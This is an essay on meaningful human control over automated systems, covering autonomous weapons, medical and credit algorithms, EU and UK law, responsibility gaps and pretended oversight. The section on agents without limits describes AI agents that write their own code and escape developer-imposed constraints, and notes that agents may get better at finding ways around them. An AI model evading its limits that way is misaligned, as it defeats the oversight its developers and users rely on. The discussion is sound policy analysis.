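Davidovic makes the strongest case that approving a system can be enough. Suppose an operator targets someone in known enemy territory who is wearing the enemy's uniform, carrying a rocket launcher and approaching a friendly base. Then suppose an autonomous system defends the base by attacking anyone who meets the same conditions. In the second case, a person has drawn a box on a map and described the targets inside it, but hasn't picked out any of them. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two cases if the data are equally good. She thinks a person should confirm each target if that makes the system safer. If the system works as well or better without that person, she is not persuaded that morality requires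 one.

The argument assumes that the description is as good as what an operator would know and that the system performs at least as well as an operator would. These conditions can be difficult to meet.

If the soldier with the launcher raises both hands, the soldier still fits the description, so the system fires. An operator would have to hold fire, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The designers could add a condition excluding targets who are surrendering, but the system would then have to recognise a white cloth, a dropped weapon or a driver who stops and gets out as reliably as a soldier would. Testers could measure whether it does. The example is therefore compatible with Davidovic's argument, but it shows how much a description has to include before the data are equally good.

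Designers can't add a condition that nobody has thought of. Suppose headquarters learns at 2 a.m. that an enemy soldier has agreed to defect and will walk to the base with a stolen launcher. An operator who is told this can hold fire, but the system can't use the information, because its sensors can't detect an agreement and its description doesn't mention one. Somebody could switch the system off for the night, but the approval was supposed to make such human intervention during operation unnecessary.

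Davidovic could reply that her conclusion doesn't apply, because the data are no longer equally good at 2 a.m. That is right, but it means an approval covers a decision only while nothing important has changed and nothing has come up that the approvers left out. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, raise this problem for a Dutch government proposal under which commanders would exercise control when they plan an attack. They think this may work for targets that planners know about and can map in advance. It works badly for a weapon such as Harpy NG, a version of HARPY that can search for radars for up to nine hours. In that time civilians may arrive, or the enemy may move a radar next to a school.

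A description can also be accurate on average but wrong in a particular case. If 2% of the people who fit it are not legitimate targets, 500 attacks will include about ten mistakes. An operator who judges all 500 individually with the same error rate will also make about ten. The operator's mistakes seem no better than the system's. Both had evidence about each person, since the system's sensors examined that person's uniform and launcher.

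The complaint is much stronger when the evidence is about other people. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and that disadvantaged students suffered most. A brilliant student at a school with a poor record could lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had done, and had good reason to object even if the overall spread of grades was realistic.

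Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. Teachers also generalise, and some have favourites, but they can notice something unusual about a student that a formula built on past results can't account for.

Davidovic's argument therefore works best where the description captures nearly everything that matters and the situation changes little between approval and action. Defence against incoming missiles is probably the clearest military example. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that nobody in international forums has challenged the autonomy of systems such as Israel's Iron Dome. The argument works much less well for people in a street, who can do many things that whoever wrote the description didn't expect.

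### What human control is for

Whether judging the class of decisions is enough also depends on why people want human control. In later work, Davidovic distinguishes five purposes: safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and institutional stability.

For safety, she would measure where people reduce harm the most and put them there. Earlier oversight will often reduce harm more, because reviewers tend to make a system's results worse when the system is better than they are. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that doing better on average doesn't mean doing better every time, because machines and people make different mistakes. Researchers trying to fool AI systems with images got them to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A person would catch such errors at a glance. Newer systems may not make those mistakes, but they may make others that nobody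 has tested for. This is a good reason to have a person check when there is time, but an officer with 1.5 seconds for each missile doesn't have enough time.

Dignity is the purpose that earlier oversight serves worst. Davidovic writes that, on most accounts, respect for the person who is killed requires a human to make the final decision. If so, no amount of testing or planning can replace that decision. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, finds it profoundly disrespectful that nobody decides whether the particular target should live or die. Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, answers that an armed robot following its algorithms no more disrespects an enemy soldier than a lion disrespects its prey. But the complaint is against the people who deploy the robot, just as a town's residents would have a complaint against someone who released a lion there, even if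 the lion itself showed them no disrespect.

A better reply to Sparrow is that armies have long killed people whom nobody chose individually. An artillery crew that shells a patch of woodland doesn't decide about each soldier in it, and few people think artillery as such violates human dignity. Perhaps it matters that the crew decides to attack those soldiers at that moment, while a planner who launches a searching weapon may not know whether it will find anyone, but this difference seems too small to justify a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves accept that some limited forms of autonomous targeting are compatible with dignity.

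The argument from dignity has more practical force outside war. A family may object to software deciding when to end a relative's treatment, however accurate it is. Doctors usually have time to make that decision themselves, so the hospital gives up very little by requiring them to.

Democratic engagement often has to happen early, because citizens can debate how much weight a parole system should give to a prisoner's age but can't debate every prisoner's case. Approval by the system's developers can't replace that debate, and the people who take part need some power over the result. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS reports that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. A public debate about the rules also doesn't let a prisoner challenge the facts behind a particular risk score.

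Consent concerns one person but has to be given before the decision. A patient can agree to let REDMOD read a scan, provided the hospital explains how often the system raises false alarms. That gives the patient some control over the system's use, although nobody has judged whether a flag it raises on the scan is correct.

Institutional stability is meant to give people a reason to trust the institution that uses the system. Davidovic suggests that sometimes the only benefit of human control is its appearance. For example, a company might keep a backup driver in its self-driving cars because pedestrians feel more comfortable, even if the driver makes no measurable difference to safety. She leaves open whether this is a good reason.

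Making pedestrians comfortable is a bad reason to keep a driver in the car if they are comfortable only because they wrongly believe the driver makes them safer. The company would be deceiving them, and they might step in front of a car they would otherwise have let pass. They would also have less reason to trust the company once they found out. The company could instead publish the crash record from its earlier oversight of the cars and let people decide how much to trust them.

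People can create a false impression of control without meaning to deceive anyone. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, retells a story from the researcher Antonio Aloisi, who was on the waiting list for a flight that an airline's algorithm had overbooked. Airport staff were there to sort out the problem and seemed able to make exceptions, but they could only give the two free seats to the first two people on the list. They could not have put a passenger travelling to a funeral ahead of one going to the beach.

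### Two conditions for responsibility

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that responsibility for a decision can rest with people who acted long before it. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the way its users decide, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

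Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. Checking this means asking what the system would do if things were different. A weapon tracks the presence of children if, in a wide range of situations, it would detect them when they were there and not report them when they weren't. It doesn't have to be perfect, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be. A program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background did not track the difference between them, even though it had given the right answers. A weapon that fires on a soldier whether or not the soldier is surrendering also fails the condition.

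The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they had chosen to drink.

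Neither condition requires anyone to act at the last moment. For example, a commander lets a ship's defences fire automatically, but only at objects too fast to be airliners, and the ship shoots down a missile before anyone on the bridge notices it. The system has responded to the commander's reasons, which were to protect the ship and spare airliners. The commander also knew what the setting would do and accepted responsibility for it. The defences are therefore under meaningful human control in this sense, although nobody made a decision about that missile.

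People can also meet the tracking condition by changing a system's surroundings, much as a commander does by setting limits. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it drives only in lanes that cyclists can't enter.

The tracing condition is fairly easy to meet with opaque systems, since it requires understanding what a system can do, not how it does it. A hospital director who knew REDMOD's error rates, and which patients they applied to, might meet the condition without knowing which features of a scan the model relies on. Tracking is harder to establish, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the system's responsiveness to be verifiable. For an opaque model this mostly means testing, which can miss flaws; the wolf detector would have passed any test in which all the wolves stood in snow.

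A system can meet both conditions and still behave badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under control because it does what the commander wants and the commander knows what it will do, and this control also makes the commander guilty.

### Responsibility gaps

The two conditions can fail even when everybody acts in good faith. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, programmers know a weapon's limits well but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because they have had too little training. There is a responsibility gap because no single person both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

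Dividing the work among more people makes such gaps more likely. At Minab, some US analysts had reportedly noticed changes at the site of the school, while the senior officers who approved the strikes had the power to leave it off the target list. Official procedures may not be enough to ensure that the people with the power to decide also have the relevant knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take over its software. A rule that makes generals responsible does not ensure that they can answer these questions, so they also need training and experience with the weapon.

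Amoroso and Tamburrini think that a gap in responsibility could remain even with a conscientious commander. The commander might truthfully say that nobody could have predicted the weapon's bizarre mistake. The programmers could say that they had only a small part in the decision, and the weapon's reviewers could say that they couldn't test it for every battlefield. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so an attack that would have been a war crime if a soldier had carried it out might lead to no conviction.

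One response is to make the state that used the weapon pay for the damage, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that this cannot replace punishment, because criminal law also publicly declares the act wrong.

That objection is convincing only if somebody did something wrong. When a well-maintained tyre bursts and a driver dies, there may be nobody to blame, and people don't usually conclude that cars are out of human control. If everyone involved with a weapon took proper care, compensation may be all that anyone owes. The troubling case is when ten people were each slightly careless and the result was terrible, but no one's carelessness was serious enough to count as an offence. Earlier oversight is prone to this because many people take part. An organisation can reduce the risk by requiring one named person to approve the whole system after learning what all the others know.

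### Blaming the nearest person

The opposite mistake is to blame somebody who couldn't have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can likewise absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

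The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were formally in command, but they lacked the knowledge that meaningful oversight requires. According to EDPS, an automatic system on the aircraft sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had been told too little about the system and had too little training, and they hesitated or struggled to override it in an emergency. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

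The tracing condition should protect operators such as pilots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots have a duty to check, before relying on a system, that it will let them do what they ought to do. But pilots also have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If the pilot did nothing wrong, responsibility for an accident may trace back to those people, or to designers who made it impossible for the pilot to check properly. This protects the pilot only if investigators keep looking after they identify who was at the controls.

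Companies can also shift responsibility by contract. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that large AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks.

This is a problem for Davidovic's suggestion that, if the aim is to assign responsibility, there is more freedom about where to place human control, and even an arbitrary assignment might do if it is clear. That is reasonable for deciding who pays, because a company that knows it will have to pay can buy insurance or charge more, but it is a poor way to decide who deserves blame. A hospital could clearly assign the night-shift radiologist responsibility for everything REDMOD misses, but the radiologist would be no better able to find those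 cancers.

### What the law requires

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that law regularly affects whether organisations keep people in the loop or remove them. The law has been less clear about what those people should do. Aziz Huq (2020) found in *A Right to a Human Decision* that Europe had embraced such a right and the United States was moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely.

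Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many of those used for hiring and credit scores, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Crick (2026) summarises the requirement in *Human rights in the loop*, overseers have to be aware of the system's limits and of automation bias and, where appropriate, must be able to disregard, override or stop an output.

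Earlier oversight alone would therefore not satisfy Article 14. But the article doesn't generally require a person to review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere the amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it might be enough for someone to monitor a fast system's overall behaviour and have the power to stop it. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

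These duties are not yet in force. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have their own safety laws (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

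Article 22 of the GDPR gives weight to the individual case, so approving a system in advance is not enough. But when an exception applies, the human intervention can come after the decision. The law often requires a person to judge the individual case, but not in real time. This works for a refused loan, which a bank can reverse a week later with little harm done, but a right to contest a missile strike would be worthless to the target because the strike can't be reversed.

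Reviewing decisions only on request also answers an objection from Tech Policy Press. *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that if there were enough workers to review every decision faithfully, there would be no need to automate. Suppose a bank's software rejects 10,000 applicants a month, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every rejection would take 5,000 hours a month. If 2% of those applicants contest the decision, reviewing their cases would take 100 hours, which is less than one full-time job. But people have to know they can object, and as Crick notes, they may not even know that AI influenced the decision.

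An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. EDPS, which says it is not offering a legal interpretation, argues that a decision is in effect automated if the employee accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is Durham Constabulary, whose officers made the final decision on whether to charge or release suspects but frequently followed an algorithm's risk category. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

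The UK GDPR also has such rules. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has given people subject to significant automated decisions the right to be told about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result, as Samiul Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026). Earlier oversight alone would not satisfy these rights either. But the safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI strongly influenced it. A government department therefore has fewer duties under Article 22C if an official signs each decision, which gives it a reason to exaggerate how much the official does.

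Samiul Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of this gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education minister ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils for its grammar schools. The House of Lords held that the minister had not found out whether the council could manage the selection without them. Under that ruling, officials must take reasonable steps to get the information they need. Huq thinks officials who rely substantially on AI should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. They would then have to judge both the system in general and the individual case, and couldn't use one judgment to avoid the other. The duty is modest, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made.

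The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants people to judge both the system and its individual decisions. Its September 2026 report makes recommendations to the government and is not law. The report's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), calls for earlier oversight through prior approval of high-risk systems, duties at every stage from design to use, and a ban on some uses. The committee also wants stronger protection against the misuse of automated decisions, and says that the "mere presence" of a person in the loop is not enough. According to Crick, it wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

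A loan officer can form an independent view of a decision by checking the applicant's income and debts. A radiologist with a REDMOD flag on a normal-looking scan would need other evidence, such as an ultrasound. Where no such evidence exists, nobody could comply with a law that required an independent view of every decision. Crick cites a 2022 study by Ben Green of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that the policies often assume people can do things that, on the evidence, they can't do reliably.

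## Using a system without oversight, or not using it

When nobody can provide the oversight that a law or policy requires, an organisation's two honest options are to use the system without meaningful oversight or not to use it.

Few systems force a choice between use without oversight and no use at all. The choice arises when nobody can correct individual decisions in time, and testing and limits on use still leave a serious risk. For example, the worst failures may be too rare to show up in a test, or an enemy may search for failures that the testers missed. A weapon that finds and attacks people in a city may well force this choice. An AI agent that issues refunds up to a daily limit does not, because the company can afford to lose that amount.

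### When the system does better alone

Davidovic argues that if a weapon works better without a person in the loop, its users will have "a very hard time justifying" keeping one there for safety's sake. Her examples include a ship's defences in autonomous mode and a group of hundreds of drones that share information and change their behaviour as they fly, so that an operator can hardly tell what they are responding to. She treats whether a person improves safety as a question of fact. The effect of overrides supports her argument, since a reviewer who spoils more decisions than they correct makes people less safe.

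Research on pilots, drivers and plant operators has led to a stricter rule, that in high-stakes work a system should generally be significantly better than a proficient expert at the particular task before it takes over. People become complacent when they oversee a reliable system, so it has to be good enough to run alone. It hardly matters, for example, that drivers never check an automatic gearbox. A weak tool that people distrust can also be fairly safe as an adviser, because they keep thinking for themselves. The dangerous systems are those that work well enough for people to relax but still need oversight.

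Requiring a wide margin also makes it less likely that a system passes the test by luck. Suppose experts make 100 errors in 10,000 cases and a system makes 90 in another 10,000. Two equally good performers would differ by ten or more errors nearly half the time, so the system may be no better than the experts. If it made only 20 errors, luck would not plausibly explain the difference.

Somebody still has to run the comparison, and the company that sells the system has an interest in the result. Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. The result also depends on which cases are chosen. Suppose doctors make 100 errors among 10,000 patients, including five among the 500 with a rare condition. A system makes 50 errors, all among those 500. It halves the total but makes an error ten times as likely for patients with the rare condition. The hospital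 could send those patients to a doctor instead, but only if it has broken down the results by condition and can identify the patients beforehand.

### Ten deaths a year, or 500 at once

An average death toll can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a region can run its chemical plants with either of two systems. System A causes ten deaths a year in separate accidents. System B has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 500 people at once, and otherwise harms nobody. B's expected toll is five deaths a year, half of A's.

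Each of the 500 loses as much as someone who dies alone, which is a good reason to prefer B. But a disaster can also overwhelm the hospitals or destroy a town, including everyone who might have helped the survivors. Anyone who counts a death in a disaster as more than twice as bad as a death in a separate accident should choose A. That weighting seems high for 500 deaths in a large country, but it would be much easier to defend for a nuclear war, from which a society might never recover.

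The bigger problem is establishing that B's yearly chance of disaster is 1%. If A causes ten deaths in its first year, its true rate is probably between about 5 and 18 deaths a year. B will most likely cause no deaths in its first decade, but that record would be consistent with a yearly chance of disaster as high as 26%, or about 130 expected deaths a year. B is safer than A only if the chance is below 2%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 150 years without a disaster.

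The 1% therefore has to come from engineers' calculations of how B could fail, which can include only the failures the engineers have thought of. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they have missed something and the true figure is 10% a year. B's expected toll is then 9.5 deaths, barely lower than A's.

Engineers can also learn from A's accidents. If they learn enough to reduce deaths by 10% a year, A will cause fewer than five deaths a year after seven years. With B, they may have nothing to learn from until the disaster happens, unless they can study its near misses.

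An overseer who could stop all of B's disasters would save five lives a year on average, and one who could stop half of them would save 2.5. Suppose each false alarm means running the plants with A for a day. The second overseer could then raise false alarms on a third of the days in the year, and the expected toll would still be no higher than five deaths.

But in about 99 years out of 100 there is no disaster to stop. If the overseer switches to A for 30 days in such a year, the expected number of deaths is 0.8 higher than with B alone. Researchers who studied the system for a few years would almost certainly conclude that B works better without the overseer. Davidovic's principle would still be right, but anyone who applied it to that study would remove a person who halves the expected number of deaths.

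If nobody can stop B as it stands, we can use these figures to estimate the benefit of making it possible to stop. Suppose the region could slow B down enough for an overseer to stop half the disasters, and the delays caused one extra death a year. The expected toll would still fall from 5 deaths a year to 3.5.

### Who would notice a new kind of failure

Removing people because a system does better alone may leave no one who can notice an unexpected failure. Around 1980, American warning computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems, according to Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*.

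A program could have made the same comparison if someone had thought to write it. The argument for keeping people is that they can sometimes make a check that nobody planned. But this is only one episode, and the officers had other instruments and enough time to consult them. On the *Vincennes*, people under more pressure mistook an airliner for an attacker. A person with no second source of evidence and no time to look would have been little help in either case.

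An organisation can also keep people checking a system without letting them override each decision. A hospital whose software reads scans by itself could have radiologists read one scan in 50 without seeing the software's answers, and investigate if the two began to disagree more often. This would not worsen the software's ordinary results, and it would keep some radiologists in practice. Bainbridge adds that designers should make automatic systems "fail obviously". A person's work may get worse gradually under strain, which is often an advantage, but a machine that fails gradually is harder to catch.

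These measures help when the first few failures are survivable. The radiologists might need months to notice a change, but the hospital could then correct it for later patients. The measures are less useful for B, because its first failure kills 500 people.

### Refusing to build

Bainbridge's rule against building some plants applies only when several other options won't work. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down themselves. For somewhat faster failures, practised responses may give them enough time.

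The remaining failures take only a few seconds and give no warning, as in a pressurised water nuclear reactor. Even an operator who had been running the plant by hand would have no useful knowledge of what was coming. The rule forbids building the plant only in this case, and only if engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The rule would not have prohibited Knight Capital's trading router, because a simple automatic limit could have stopped it. The rule also leaves people to decide which harms are unacceptable. Engineers can show that an automatic response is reliable only for the failures they know about, because nobody can simulate unknown faults, a point Bainbridge makes about training simulators.

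Her rule is about speed, but a similar rule for complexity would be reasonable. Under it, nobody should use a system if neither a person nor an automatic check could recognise an error before it caused permanent and unacceptable harm. Opacity alone would not rule a system out. A hospital could still use REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, because doctors can follow up a false alarm with other tests.

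Refusing to use a system can also lead to deaths. If the region decides that 500 deaths at once are unacceptable and keeps A, about five more people will die each year than if it had chosen B. Nobody will know which of A's ten victims would have lived under B. Their families will blame an accident at a plant, and probably nobody will blame the officials who rejected B.

The weight this deserves depends on what people would use instead. A country that decides against a nuclear reactor can get its electricity elsewhere, though other power stations also kill people. A ship's crew without automatic defences may have no other protection against a missile that arrives in 25 seconds. Officials who reject B can reconsider if engineers find a way to stop its disasters, whereas nobody can undo a disaster. But reconsidering won't bring back the people who died in the meantime.

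### Agents without limits

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out a class of AI agents. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a developer has written, and at the third, it chooses which tools to use and how. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop, but uses only functions that people have provided. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

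Mitchell and colleagues oppose development at the top level, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for instance, prevent it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such a barrier in a way no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

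The qualification about constraints matters a lot now that coding agents routinely write and run software. An agent that does so inside a secure test environment seems acceptable under the definition, but not under the simpler description of the top level. The proposal is easier to defend if it bans only agents that can escape their limits, rather than all agents that write code. Developers would then have to show that the limits hold, which gets harder as agents get better at finding ways around them.

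Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms. But in their review of products and research, they found that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, although it also increases risks to safety, security and privacy. They did not measure these effects, so they can't show at what level of autonomy the harm starts to exceed the benefit. They also discuss the hope that very capable AI could help with climate change and hunger, and reply that people should keep some control over such AI as well. That is convincing if keeping some control sacrifices little of the benefit. If it sacrifices a lot, refusing full autonomy also harms people, including those who go hungry for longer.

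A narrower system often avoids the dilemma. An insurer could let software accept claims and have staff decide any claim it doesn't accept. The software's mistakes would cost the insurer money, but they wouldn't cause any customer to lose a valid claim.

### Banning some weapons

Davidovic doubts that a person needs to confirm every target, but she suggests that there may be cases where people should not use AI. Her example is killer robots that use facial recognition.

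Governments have been trying to agree on which weapons an international ban would cover. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries approved a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A ban on all such weapons would also cover ships' automatic missile defences.

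A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is easier to justify than a ban on those that intercept missiles, because people can surrender. Soldiers can also make these decisions themselves, though some will die doing work that a machine could have done. A state that gave up such weapons alone might fear a faster opponent, so the ban would have to be international.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons will not come soon. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed one. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that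 existing law already covers these weapons. The conference belongs to a convention whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night of talks. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted the prohibitions and restrictions. A group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding.

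Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that, according to activists, armies have already used drones that can choose and strike targets independently in a few places, but not yet widely. States may find it harder to give these weapons up once their forces depend on them. Løvold thinks that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could then agree on a treaty without Russia or the United States, but the treaty would not bind either country unless that country joined.

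The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. If nobody can exercise such control over a system, a rule that requires it amounts to a ban on using the system, unless states are allowed to comply in form only.

### Why pretended oversight can be worse

Suppose the region chooses B and employs an operator with a stop button. Officials announce that the operator will prevent half the disasters, which would reduce the expected toll from 5 deaths a year to 2.5. But the disasters would happen too fast for the operator to recognise them, so the expected toll is still 5. Another company then offers system C, which has no operator and an expected toll of 4. The officials turn it down because 4 is more than 2.5. As a result, one more person is expected to die each year because the officials relied on a safeguard that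 could not work.

If the officials had openly used B without oversight, they would have compared five with four and bought C. If they had refused to use any system that nobody could stop, they would at least have known what they were giving up. Pretending that people oversee B hides the choice, so nobody asks whether its benefits justify its risks or whether something else would be safer.

Davidovic thinks the demand for human control can encourage this. If people insist that every AI weapon must have meaningful oversight, they imply that every AI weapon can have it. A weapon that passes the official review then appears to have such oversight, and people stop looking for other safeguards or considering whether to use the weapon at all.

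Pretence does not always lead to more deaths, however. Bainbridge observed that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. If the region's residents would reject B without an operator and insist on A, the useless operator saves about five lives a year. If officials therefore kept quiet about the operator's inability to stop a disaster, they would be relying on their own estimate of B's risk, which nobody can check against experience for more than a century, and the residents would not know there was anything to question. The officials could instead publish the estimate, admit that the operator can't stop a disaster, and try to persuade people that B is still the safer choice. They might fail, in which case the region would keep A.
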